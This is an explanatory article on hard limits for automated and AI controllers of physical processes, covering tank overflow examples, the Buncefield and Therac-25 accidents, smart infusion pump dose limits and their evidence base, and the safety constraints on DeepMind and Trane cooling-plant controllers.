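# Hard limits on what an AI system may do when it controls a physical process

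## What a hard limit is and what it can guarantee

A hard limit is a bound on the commands that a controller can send to a machine. A device or program outside the controller enforces it, and neither the controller nor its user can exceed it while the machine runs. A soft limit sets off a warning that the user can override. Engineers built hard limits long before AI controlled equipment, and much of the thinking about them comes from chemical plants and medical machines.

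Software now doses insulin, runs cooling plants and moves robots, often without a person approving each command. Some of that software learned its behaviour from data, so nobody can tell in advance what it will do. A hard limit on its output is useful because it holds whatever the program computes, but how much safety it provides depends largely on how directly the commands can cause harm.

### The control loop

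NIST, the American standards agency, describes a basic control loop in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial equipment. A sensor measures a physical property of a process and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, the setpoint, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a circuit breaker, carries out the command, which changes the process, and the sensor measures it again. In a large plant, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to simpler controllers in the field, which operate the valves.

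A controller's action space is the set of all commands it can send. A hard limit restricts that space, and the natural place for it is between the controller and the actuator. A cap on output in the controller's own program is weaker, because a fault that corrupts the calculation can also corrupt the cap.

A hard limit can also apply one level up, to the setpoint. It then restricts what the program can request, but doesn't guarantee the result. For example, a program may be allowed to ask a building's heating for any temperature from 18 to 24 degrees. The room's actual temperature depends on the lower-level controller, the boiler and the weather.

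### Kinds of limit

The simplest hard limit is a fixed range, x ≤ a ≤ y, where a is the command. For example, a pump might be limited to between 0 and 10 litres a minute. The device that enforces the limit needs only the command as input, and sometimes a metal stop on a valve stem is enough.

A rate limit bounds how fast the command may change: |aₜ − aₜ₋₁| ≤ r, where aₜ is the current command and aₜ₋₁ the previous one. It protects equipment from jolts. The enforcing device has to store the previous command. Small steps can still add up to any value, so designers normally pair a rate limit with a range.

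A cumulative limit caps the total effect of many commands over a period, for instance 50 litres in an hour. Enforcing it requires a clock and a running total. A power cut or a new session may reset the total. If the count restarts every hour on the hour, a pump running at 10 litres a minute can also deliver 50 litres between 1.55 and 2.00 and another 50 by 2.05.

A limit can also be a range that depends on the current state s of the process, x(s) ≤ a ≤ y(s). For example, a pump may run at up to 10 litres a minute while the tank is less than half full, and at up to 2 litres a minute once it is half full. Safety filters, which correct each command based on the machine's current state, are the most developed form of this idea. The device that enforces such a limit needs a sensor, so the limit is only as reliable as the sensor's readings.

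An interlock blocks an action until a required condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not start while its door is open. The mechanism can be as simple as a switch that breaks a circuit, but it still relies on the switch to detect correctly whether the door is closed.

Limits also differ in how they treat commands that nobody anticipated. A list of forbidden commands allows everything it does not name, including any dangerous command the designer forgot. If the designer instead lists the permitted commands and forgets a useful one, the machine refuses it and stands idle, and users report the problem. For dangerous equipment, such a report is a much better way to learn of an omission. A numerical range is a permitted list in this sense, because it refuses every value outside it.

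Permitted lists can still allow unsafe combinations of actions. Opening the inlet and closing the drain may each be safe alone, but doing both floods the floor. A plant with 20 valves, each open or shut, has 2²⁰ possible settings, a little over a million, which is too many for people to inspect one by one.

### Action constraints and outcome constraints

An action constraint is a rule about the command an AI system sends. To enforce x ≤ a ≤ y, a device compares the command a with the limits x and y, and clips or refuses any command outside them. If the device works, no command outside the range reaches the actuator. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the tank, the patient or the weather. Rate limits and cumulative limits are also action constraints, because they depend only on the new command and those already sent.

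An outcome constraint is a rule about what the process does afterwards: c(s) ≤ u, where c(s) is the quantity people care about, such as a liquid level or a temperature, and u is the highest acceptable value. No device can clip a liquid level. It can only choose commands, and to choose them it needs a model of the process:

s′ = f(s, a, w)

The next state s′ = f(s, a, w) depends on the present state s, the command a, and disturbances w that the controller does not choose, such as a blocked pipe. To guarantee the limit, a designer has to show that c(f(s, a, w)) ≤ u for every disturbance w in an assumed set W. Even a mathematically correct proof guarantees the limit in practice only if f describes the real process, W includes every disturbance that actually occurs, and the measured state matches the real one.

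State-dependent ranges and interlocks have features of both kinds of constraint. The device checks the command before sending it, as with an action constraint, but the bound comes from a measurement, so a measurement error shifts the bound.

### A tank that overflows within its limits

Suppose a 100-litre tank is half full. A controller runs the inlet pump, a hard limit caps the inflow at 10 litres a minute, and the drain removes 4 litres a minute. If the controller keeps commanding 10 litres a minute, the limit allows every command and the tank gains 6 litres a minute. The 50 litres of free space fill in 50 ÷ 6 ≈ 8.3 minutes, and the tank then overflows even though the inflow never exceeded the limit.

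A tighter action constraint would have prevented this. If the inflow is capped at 4 litres a minute, the level cannot rise as long as the drain removes water at that rate, but if the drain is blocked, the tank overflows after 12.5 minutes. A cumulative limit of 50 litres, in force until somebody measures the tank again, prevents an overflow even with the drain completely blocked, provided the tank was half full at the start. But it also stops the pump after 5 minutes at full flow, even if the drain is working and the tank still has room at 80 litres. An action constraint can therefore guarantee an outcome only by relying on a worst-case assumption about the process, and a more pessimistic assumption makes the tank less useful.

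The usual remedy is a level trip, a gauge connected to a valve that shuts the inlet at a chosen height. Choosing the height already takes some modelling. Suppose the valve takes half a minute to close, with full flow until it does, and the gauge may be wrong by 2 litres. If the drain is working, up to 3 more litres collect before the valve shuts, so the trip could be set at 95 litres. If it is blocked, 5 more litres collect, and the trip has to be set at 93. A careful designer picks 93. In normal conditions, the trip then acts after about 7 minutes and the floor stays dry.

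If the gauge sticks at 60 litres, a level the water reaches after 100 seconds, the trip keeps comparing 60 with 93 and leaves the inlet open. The tank overflows after 8.3 minutes, as it would without a trip.

Something very like this happened on 11 December 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, a pipeline was filling a 6-million-litre tank with petrol when, at 3.05 in the morning, the level gauge's reading stopped changing while the petrol kept rising. Three alarms depended on that gauge, so none of them could sound. An independent switch, set above the alarm levels, should have closed the pipeline valves automatically. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but nobody had fitted one, apparently because the installers thought the padlock was there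 to prevent tampering. Petrol began to spill at 5.37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after 6.00. The explosion, early on a Sunday morning, injured over 40 people but killed nobody.

### Independent layers of protection

Engineers normally guard against a stuck sensor by adding protection that does not use that sensor. Chemical engineers call such protection an independent protection layer if it meets certain conditions. According to the Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, the layer must be independent of the event that starts the trouble and of the other layers, and it must be able to stop the accident, which includes acting fast enough. The plant must maintain the layer, and someone must have validated its claimed failure rate. The plant must also document all this and audit it periodically.

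A safety instrumented system is a layer of this type. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, separate from those that run the plant day to day. When it detects a dangerous condition, it puts the process into a safe state, usually stopped or switched off.

Engineers rate such a layer by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when something calls on it. The international standard IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels:

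| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

These figures apply to functions that have to act at most once a year. For functions that have to act more often, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. A limiter that a learned controller triggers every few minutes belongs in this second class, so a rating given to a rarely used shutdown valve does not apply to it.

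The appeal of layers lies in multiplication. Suppose the tank's ordinary level control fails once in ten years, that an alarm and the operator who should respond to it fail one time in 10, and that a safety instrumented system fails one time in 100. Then the tank overflows

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times per year,

or once in 10,000 years. The sum is valid only if the layers are independent. In general the probability that A and B both fail is the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B fails *given that A has failed*. Suppose the ordinary control fails because its gauge sticks, and suppose the alarm and the shutdown read the same gauge. Both then fail every time they are needed. The two last factors become 1, and the expected rate returns to one overflow in ten years. A factor of a thousand has gone, although every component is as reliable as before. This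 is a common-cause failure, one fault that disables both a controller and the layer meant to protect against it.

At Buncefield, the gauge and the switch were separate devices and failed for separate mechanical reasons, but one contractor had supplied and installed the switch and also maintained the gauge, and one site management oversaw both. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months and that no one had established why. *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007), from the official inquiry by the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, called for automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauging system. This is sound advice, but separate wiring would not have ensured that the switch's padlock was fitted, so the Board also asked operators to review their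 maintenance and proof testing.

### Therac-25

The best-known argument for independence comes from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold from late 1982 to treat tumours with electrons or X-rays. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The company chose not to duplicate all of that hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software to keep patients safe. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) recounts how the machines gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries.

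Some of the software faults depended on timing, so a quick edit to the prescription at the wrong moment could leave the machine in a dangerous state. Thousands of hours of ordinary use had not exposed the problem. The machine's radiation detectors also gave a false reading, much like a stuck gauge, because the concentrated beam saturated them and they indicated a *low* dose.

The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors because the manufacturer assumed that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number. Multiplying probabilities accounts only for the failures included in the calculation, and this calculation omitted the main one.

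The older Therac-20 suggests that bad code alone did not cause the accidents. Investigators later found related faults in its software, which nobody had noticed because the hardware interlocks were still in place and no patient came to harm. The two machines differed in other ways, but accident records seldom offer a closer comparison. In 1987 the company recalled the Therac-25 and added, among other changes, a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse.

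Leveson and Turner concluded that designers should not give software sole responsibility for safety. They rejected the idea that fixing each fault as it turned up would be enough: "There is always another software bug." Industry has only partly followed their advice. Leveson reports in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the events, that software still often replaces standard hardware backups and interlocks in aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants, and often controls the hardware backups that remain.

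### Human approval and human supervision

A person can also be a layer of protection, in two roles. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out. Under human supervision, the machine carries on unless a person watching it intervenes. Usage of these terms varies. NIST, for example, applies "human in the loop" to monitoring stations where a person reads the sensor values and decides what to do.

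Human approval is usually a stronger safeguard than an automatic limit, but approving commands one at a time leaves the same gap between action and outcome. In the tank example, a person who sees a request to run the pump at 10 litres a minute, well within the rules, has every reason to approve it. Approval helps prevent the overflow only if the person also checks the level and works out how long the pump can run.

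Supervision needs a trustworthy reading, enough time, and a means of stopping the process. The Buncefield supervisors depended on the gauge that had stuck. Their screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and that night the display for the overfilling tank was at or near the back of a stack of windows. A red emergency stop button on the screen had never been connected to anything, and some of the supervisors did not know this. To shut off the pipeline by hand, they would have had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the site next door. The Therac-25's operators also lacked a trustworthy reading, because their console gave them no way to detect an overdose.

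Safety analysts are therefore unsure how much to rely on people. The Process Improvement Institute notes that a human can be the initiating cause of an accident or a layer of protection against it. It adds that human error rates at a given site are hard to estimate, which is one reason some companies give human layers no credit. The 1 in 10 figure used above for the alarm and its operator is thus more a convention than a measurement.

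Many processes run too fast for a person to approve each command. NIST holds that human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations, but it also observes that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably, and that some control loops complete a cycle in milliseconds. A supervisor can follow the trend on a screen, but the limits and trips must respond automatically to anything that goes wrong between glances.

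## Hospital infusion pumps with maximum doses

An infusion pump pushes fluid from a bag or syringe into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse sets. A "smart" pump also checks the nurse's entry against dose limits the hospital has stored in it. By 2020 nearly 88% of American hospitals had smart pumps, according to a survey cited in *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability on Reducing Medication Administration Errors* (Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues, 2025).

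The software in these "smart" pumps compares the dose with a limit stored in a table. It does not use AI. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, a 2026 report by an expert panel, still describes AI in such pumps as a future possibility. Insulin pumps that set the dose automatically are a different kind of device.

Infusion pumps have maximum doses because a single wrong entry can kill. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, described typical cases. In one, someone programs nitroglycerin in micrograms per kilogram per minute when the order was in micrograms per minute, and the patient receives 60 times the intended dose. In another, a bag of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, runs into the patient in one hour instead of 24.

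### How the drug library works

The hospital first builds a drug library, a table of drugs with their standard concentrations, dosing units and limits. The limits vary by care area, because intensive care units give doses that would be alarming on a general ward. American Nurse (2021) advises hospitals to have a team from several professions, including the staff who will use the pumps, design and test the library.

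At the bedside, the nurse selects the care area, the drug and its concentration, and then enters the dose. For some drugs the nurse also enters the patient's weight. The software works out how fast the pump must run:

flow rate (ml per hour) = dose per hour ÷ concentration

The pump then compares the dose with the limits. A dose inside the normal range can start at once. If the dose is beyond a soft limit, the nurse has to confirm an alert first. If it is beyond a hard limit, the nurse cannot override it and has to change the entry or stop using the library. Some pumps also have a soft rate limit, which triggers an alert when a new rate differs from the current one by more than a set percentage. The pump logs the alerts and the nurse's responses, which the hospital can use to find limits that need changing.

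Nurses can leave the drug library by switching the pump to basic mode, in which they type a flow rate, as on an older pump. The pump's hard limit therefore applies only when the nurse uses the library, whereas a metal stop on a valve stem always applies.

### A tenfold error and a twofold error

If an order is for 1,300 units of heparin an hour and the bag contains 100 units per millilitre, the correct flow is 13 ml an hour. In this hypothetical example, the library has a soft maximum of 2,500 units an hour and a hard maximum of 4,000.

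If the order is 1,300 units an hour and the nurse types an extra zero, the entry becomes 13,000 and the pump will not start. If the nurse enters 2,600, double the order, the pump shows a soft alert and starts after one confirmation. After ten hours the patient has received 26,000 units instead of 13,000. If the order is 1,000 units an hour, a doubled entry of 2,000 doesn't set off an alert.

In general, if the order is for a dose d, the entry is wrong by a factor k and the hard maximum is H, the pump stops the infusion only when

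kd > H, or k > H/d.

An entry for the order of 1,300 units exceeds the maximum only if it is more than about three times too high. For a patient who needs only 300 units an hour, the entry has to be more than 13 times too high, so a tenfold error triggers at most a soft alert. The pump has no copy of the order, so it cannot calculate how many times too high the entry is and can only check whether the dose would be plausible for some patient in that care area.

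A lower hard limit would catch more errors, but the limit has to stay above the largest dose that any patient in the care area properly needs, or the pump will block correct orders. Stopping a pump that is filling a tank is usually safe, but blocking an infusion can harm a patient who depends on it to keep their blood pressure up. Hospitals therefore have good reason to set hard limits high and use soft limits for doubtful doses below them.

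### What a maximum dose cannot detect

A dose limit is an action constraint on one number. It doesn't account for what is in the bag, which patient is connected to the pump, or how that patient will react. In one English hospital, a nurse had selected Hartmann's solution in the drug library when the bag held saline. The rate was right and the patient was in little danger, but the pump would also have accepted a dangerous mix-up.

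Errors in concentration are even harder to catch. Suppose a painkiller contains 10 mg per millilitre, but the pump is set to 1 mg per millilitre. To give 1 mg, the pump delivers a full millilitre, so the patient receives a tenfold overdose while the screen shows a normal dose. A drug library reduces this risk by offering only standard concentrations, but the nurse still has to pick the one that matches the bag.

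| Error | Does a dose limit stop it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| Extra zero, or wrong unit | Yes, if the result exceeds the hard limit | Sending the order to the pump electronically |
| Wrong dose within the normal range | No | Sending the order to the pump electronically |
| Wrong drug in the bag | No | Scanning a bar code on the bag |
| Wrong patient | No | Scanning a bar code on the wristband |
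| Unsuitable order | Only if the dose is extreme | Review by a pharmacist or doctor |
| Bad reaction to a normal dose | No | Monitoring the patient |

How much the limits help depends on how often each of these errors occurs, and on how often it injures someone.

### Evidence from the wards

On one day in January 2003, teams of nurses and pharmacists at a 725-bed teaching hospital in Chicago compared 426 running infusions with the written orders. They found 389 errors, and two-thirds of the infusions had at least one. Most of the errors were unlikely to cause harm, and many concerned labels or missing wristbands. In 37 cases the pump was running at the wrong rate, but the investigators attributed only three of these to a programming mistake.

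They then asked how many of the errors a smart pump would have prevented if staff had used it fully, and found one. A patient was getting 200 units of heparin an hour instead of 1,300. Because the dose was too small, the pump's library would have needed a minimum as well as a maximum to catch the error.

This result is weaker evidence against dose limits than it looks, because the teams watched for only nine hours. Manufacturers claimed at the time that smart pumps would avert one potentially life-threatening error every 2.6 days in a 350-bed hospital. At that rate, a 725-bed hospital would average about 0.3 such errors in nine hours, so seeing none proves little. The study does show that programming slips were a small share of everyday errors.

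A later study started from injuries instead. It reviewed the records of 4,604 critically ill adults at two American hospitals, before and after the hospitals replaced ordinary pumps with smart ones, and identified 100 preventable injuries from intravenous drugs. Only four involved a type of error that the new pumps checked for, two before the change and two after. Overdoses played a part in 29 of the injuries, but the pumps did not check single quick doses, and their allowed dose ranges seemed too wide for some patients. In 45 of the injuries, staff failed to intervene when a problem appeared. A company that sold the pumps paid for the study, which makes the unfavorable result more credible.

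A controlled trial published in 2005 tested the alerts. Critically ill patients had smart pumps throughout, but the alerts were off during the first and third of a series of eight-week periods. Across 744 admissions, the investigators counted 219 medication errors, 25 of which caused preventable injuries. They found no significant reduction in injuries when the alerts were on. With so few injuries, the trial could have detected only a very large effect, and nurses used the safety features inconsistently, so it remains unclear whether the limits would prevent injuries if everyone used them.

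Schnock, Dykes and colleagues later observed 1,164 infusions at ten American hospitals that routinely used smart pumps, and found at least one error in 60% of the infusions (*The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps*, 2017). About 65% of the errors were violations of rules on labels and tubing, according to the trade magazine Infection Control Today. Only five errors were serious enough to require extra monitoring or likely to cause temporary harm.

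That study had no comparison group. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018) covered 2,008 infusions at 16 English hospital trusts, some with smart pumps and some without. The error rate was 10.3% with smart pumps and 10.8% with other pumps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Infusions that ran by gravity, without a pump, had an error rate of 21.5%, so Lyons and colleagues suggested that replacing these might be more urgent than buying smart pumps.

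The dose limits applied to only 56% of the 640 smart-pump infusions observed in England. About a third of the infusions had no suitable entry in the library, and staff used the library for 356 of the other 424. Error rates were not significantly lower for these 356 either, but the observers looked only at infusions already running. If a hard limit had blocked an entry and the nurse had corrected it, the observers would have recorded a correct infusion.

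Reviews of the whole literature reach more favourable but cautious conclusions. *Benefits and risks of using smart pumps to reduce medication error rates* (2014), a summary on the American government site AHRQ PSNet, reports that a systematic review found evidence that the pumps can prevent errors and injuries. Sánchez Piedra, Roncal Redín and Martín Sánchez (2026), in *Benefits and risks of using smart infusion pumps for parenteral drug administration*, a review for Spain's health technology agency, conclude that the pumps may reduce errors in programming doses and rates. They add that the effect on injuries remains uncertain because most studies are before-and-after comparisons within a single hospital and measure how staff use the pumps.

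A working hard limit almost certainly blocks an absurd entry made through the drug library, but it is much less clear whether hospitals with such limits injure fewer patients.

### Overrides and bypasses

Pump logs record far more infusions than any observer can watch. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. Its authors work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer, and the data come from one type of pump between 2014 and 2020.

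| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Override impossible |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large change of rate | 20.3 | 97.8% |

A soft alert changed the nurse's entry only about one time in 16. The nurses may have been right the other 15 times. When a doctor wants a patient's dose raised sharply, the rate-change alert goes off even if nothing is wrong. Souza and colleagues say that high override rates often reflect expected alerts of this kind, but their data do not include the reasons for overrides or what happened to the patients. Nurses who dismiss alerts for correct doses all day may also dismiss the rare alert for a wrong one, a problem known as alert fatigue.

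The same logs contain 425,898 "good catches", alerts after which the entry was recorded as changed. Hard limits account for 68% of them, even though they produce the fewest alerts. This high share is expected because the study appears to count every hard-limit alert as a catch. Some of these alerts may have been triggered by correct orders for unusual patients, and after others the nurse may have switched to basic mode. Souza and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from the figures how many catches prevented harm.

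Staff ran about 4% of the infusions in basic mode. Use of the library ranged from 73% to 99% across data sets, so bypassing it is not inevitable. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control of IV medications* summarises an American audit from 2006 in which nurses used the library for 99.6% of drug infusions two weeks after the pumps arrived, and about three alerts a day led them to change a dose. The simplest reason for bypassing the library is that the drug isn't in it, as was often the case in England. Other reasons are time pressure and a hard limit that blocks a dose the patient needs.

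### What hospitals and regulators did

Much of the response has been to maintain the pumps' drug libraries. American Nurse recommends updating the library regularly, as new drugs and shortages change what nurses give, and having an oversight team study the pump data and error reports. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, set a target of 95% for library use. Meeting it may not be enough, because institutions above and below 95% had similar rates of alerts and overrides in the Baxter data. AHRQ PSNet reports that a package of safety measures, which Schnock and others tested in several hospitals, also failed to lower the rate of potentially harmful errors.

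The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, and an association of medical equipment specialists held a summit on infusion pumps in 2010. According to *A review of human factors and infusion pumps*, the summit considered 56,000 reported incidents and 710 deaths related to intravenous infusions. The summit attributed a high proportion of serious events to errors in using the pumps, and called for safer designs and clearer procedures. Lyons and colleagues note that the American government also paid hospitals to adopt health information technology, including bar-code scanning and electronic links.

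The most promising technical change is to link the pump to the patient's electronic record, so that the order is sent to the pump without anyone retyping it. This removes typing errors, which a dose limit can catch only when they are large. In the heparin example, the pump would receive the rate of 1,300 units an hour from the record, so the nurse would not risk entering 2,600 by mistake. The dose limits still apply, and they are needed because the link would also transmit a doctor's mistaken order.

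Borrelli and colleagues, who work for the pump manufacturer BD, found only three studies that measured errors before and after hospitals made this link. At three hospitals in San Diego, errors that the link could affect fell from 37.7 to 31.9 per 100 infusions, a drop of about 15%. At two children's hospitals in Kentucky, the error rate fell by about 55%, from only 27 errors in 144,000 infusions to 14 in 165,000. An Australian intensive care unit cut unintended deviations from 20.9% of infusions to 2.0%. Error rates in the first two studies differ by a factor of more than a thousand, which suggests that the investigators were counting very different things. None of the three studies measured injuries to patients. According to surveys cited in the review, only 9 to 15% of American hospitals have such links.

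### The nurse as source of error and as check

A human in the loop usually checks a machine, but with a smart pump, the software checks the nurse's command. The pump doesn't start until a person has chosen the dose and pressed start, yet patients still receive tenfold overdoses, because requiring a person's approval does not help much when that person made the mistake.

A soft alert requires the nurse who entered the dose to confirm it. This can catch a typing error, since the nurse knows what they meant to type. But if they misread the order, they will probably check the alert against the same misread figure and confirm the dose. A second nurse who reads the order afresh is a more independent check, and so is a hard limit, though it only stops extreme doses.

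Nurses also correct errors that no dose limit could detect. Lyons and colleagues recorded several cases in which nurses noticed an inaccurate prescription and gave the right treatment. In one case, however, nurses wrongly assumed that the doctor had made a mistake. The doctor had prescribed an antibiotic over three hours because the patient's kidneys were not working properly, and had recorded the reason in the notes. The nurses had not read the notes and gave the drug in three to five minutes. The drug is usually given that quickly, so a limit wide enough for other patients would have allowed it.

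## Cooling plants controlled by Google DeepMind's software

A data centre's computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and they overheat if the cooling plant stops. In several of its data centres, Google has put software that learned from past operation in control of the cooling plant. The software chooses the commands and people and simpler programs check them, which is the reverse of a smart pump, where software checks the dose a nurse has chosen.

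### From advice to direct control

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began with a system that only gave advice. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe training neural networks, programs that learn numerical patterns from examples, on records from thousands of sensors. One set of networks predicted a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy use of its computers. Two other sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend changes that took the plant outside its operating constraints. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

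Google reported that DeepMind's software cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The published evidence is thin. It consists of a test at one live data centre, with a graph of a typical day on which PUE drops when the recommendations start and rises again when they stop. The saving for the whole building is much smaller. Evans and Gao put it at 15% of the PUE overhead, which is the energy used for anything other than computing. At a site with a PUE of 1.2, that would lower PUE to 1.17 and cut total energy use by 2.5%.

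*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned from the advice, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment. But following it took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. In August 2018 Google announced that the software now controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud reads the sensors, predicts the effects of different combinations of actions, and sends the site the best combination that meets the program's safety constraints.

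The operators thus moved from approving the software's actions to supervising them. Gamble and Gao attribute the change to the work that approval required, and report no test of whether approval had been catching errors.

### Google's eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that are meant to keep the system safe:

- The program estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
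- Two separate layers check the chosen actions before the plant carries them out.
- A monitor watches continuously for breaches of the safety constraints.
- If the AI system breaches them, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
- The transfer is smooth, to prevent sudden changes in the plant.
- The cloud program and the site stay in constant communication.
- The site's ordinary rules remain available as a backup.
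- Operators can override the AI at any time.

The two-layer check is the closest of these to a hard limit. In the cloud, the program compares its chosen actions with a list of safety constraints that the data centre's operators drew up. When the instructions reach the site, the local control system checks them against its own constraints. The local check still works if the cloud program has a fault or something corrupts the message on the way. Neither check guards against a danger that is missing from both lists.

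Monitoring and failover act after a breach has happened, so they limit how long it lasts. Servers overheat if the cooling stops, so failover has to switch to a safe state that keeps the plant running. Google uses a fallback controller for this, the same kind of rule-based program that runs most industrial plants.

Google also confined the software to a narrow operating range, accepting that this would reduce the savings. A narrow range leaves a margin for error between the program's limits and the point where equipment could be damaged. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Even with this restriction, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, as the program gathered more data. These figures compare each period with the plant's own history, so changes in weather or equipment may account for part of the gain.

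Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable, but they don't say how often the local check rejected a command or how often the backup took over. Without those counts, readers can't tell whether the limits prevented trouble or were never needed.

### The Trane trial

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives much more detail about how such a system works. It covers a later experiment outside Google's own buildings, run with Trane, which supplies building management systems. The experiment tested a program called BCOOLER on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, but BCOOLER controls more equipment, and demand for cooling in these buildings changes more from hour to hour.

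Both sites had a chiller plant. Cold water circulates through the buildings and returns warm. A chiller, in effect a large refrigerator, moves the heat into a second loop of water, called the condenser loop. Outdoor cooling towers then release the heat into the air. In cold weather the plant can cool the water without refrigeration, which engineers call free cooling. Trane's existing controller ran this equipment with fixed rules.

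BCOOLER reads 50 measurements every five minutes and answers with 12 numbers. At one of the sites, they had these ranges:

| Command | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Water temperature for each of three chillers (three commands) | 40 to 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C) |
| Number of chillers refrigerating | 0 to 3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52 °F |
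| Number of cooling towers | 1 to 3 |
| Cooling tower temperature | 40 to 100 °F |
| Condenser water flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute |
| Number of condenser water pumps | 1 to 3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled water loop | 12.5 to 20 psi |
| Number of chilled water pumps | 1 to 3 |

Many of these commands are setpoints. Limiting each command to a range would still allow some very bad combinations, such as no chiller running in either mode on the hottest day of the year. BCOOLER therefore had 59 action constraints, including some on combinations of commands. It also had 24 outcome constraints on later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant.

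The managers required BCOOLER never to break an action constraint but accepted a small amount of violation of the outcome constraints. Luo and colleagues considered limits on future measurements impossible to guarantee.

### How the program chooses a command

BCOOLER begins by generating candidate commands. Even with only four values for each of the seven continuous settings, the table above allows about 7 million combinations (4⁷ × 432). The program builds the combinations one setting at a time and drops any that break an action constraint as it goes, which leaves about 100,000. Most candidates are close to the previous command, and none moves a continuous setting by more than a maximum step, which acts as a rate limit.

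Ten neural networks then predict the effects of each candidate over the next 15 minutes. The networks have the same design but start from different random values and process the training data in a different order, so their predictions differ somewhat. For each candidate, the program calculates the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the ten predictions for the plant's energy use and for each of the 24 outcomes.

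A candidate passes an outcome constraint with upper limit u only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the mean prediction, σ is the standard deviation, and α sets the safety margin. Luo and colleagues used α = 1. The less the networks agree, the further below the limit a candidate has to stay. Among the survivors, the program normally picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding one standard deviation as a penalty for uncertainty.

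In 5% of decisions, the system explores instead. It *subtracts* the standard deviation from the predicted energy use and chooses at random, with a preference for low totals, so it tends to try commands that might use little energy. These commands must meet the same constraints as all the others.

For an example with invented numbers, suppose the water leaving the plant must stay at or below 45 °F. A candidate with a chiller setpoint of 53 °F never reaches the networks, because the permitted range ends at 52. Four others do:

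| Candidate | Predicted peak water temperature (°F) | With margin (°F) | Predicted power (kW) | With penalty (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chillers at 44 °F | 43.9 ± 0.3 | 44.2 | 410 ± 5 | 415 |
| B: chillers at 45 °F | 44.6 ± 0.2 | 44.8 | 398 ± 6 | 404 |
| C: chillers at 45 °F, towers working harder | 44.5 ± 0.3 | 44.8 | 392 ± 20 | 412 |
| D: chillers at 46 °F | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 45.3 | 385 ± 8 | 393 |

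D uses the least power, and its mean predicted temperature is within the limit, but adding the margin raises that prediction to 45.3 °F, so the program discards D. Of the other three, B has the lowest power after the penalty, so the program sends B. If this had been an exploratory decision, C would have been the most likely choice, because its power could be as low as 372 kW.

### How much the prediction filter can guarantee

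One standard deviation is a modest margin. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with that spread, a candidate at the edge of the filter would break the limit about 16% of the time. The real risk could be higher or lower, because the spread measures only how much the ten networks' predictions differ. The networks all learn from the same data, so they can make the same mistake, which leaves the margin small when the prediction is wrong. Searching 100,000 candidates makes this worse. If warmer water saves energy, a command whose temperature the networks underestimate will pass the filter and appear to save energy.

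A more basic problem early on was that Luo and colleagues' networks often ignored the commands completely. Most of the data came from Trane's controller, which followed fixed rules and seldom varied many of its settings, so the networks could predict the plant's behaviour well from its current state alone. A network that ignores the commands predicts the same temperature for every candidate, so the filter passes all of them or none.

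The standard measure of prediction error did not reveal this. The researchers found it by changing one command at a time, for example from two chillers to one at low load, and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They then restricted the inputs to measurements and commands known to matter. Eventually they trained the networks only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller. This kind of filter therefore depends on someone having already tried varied commands on the real plant.

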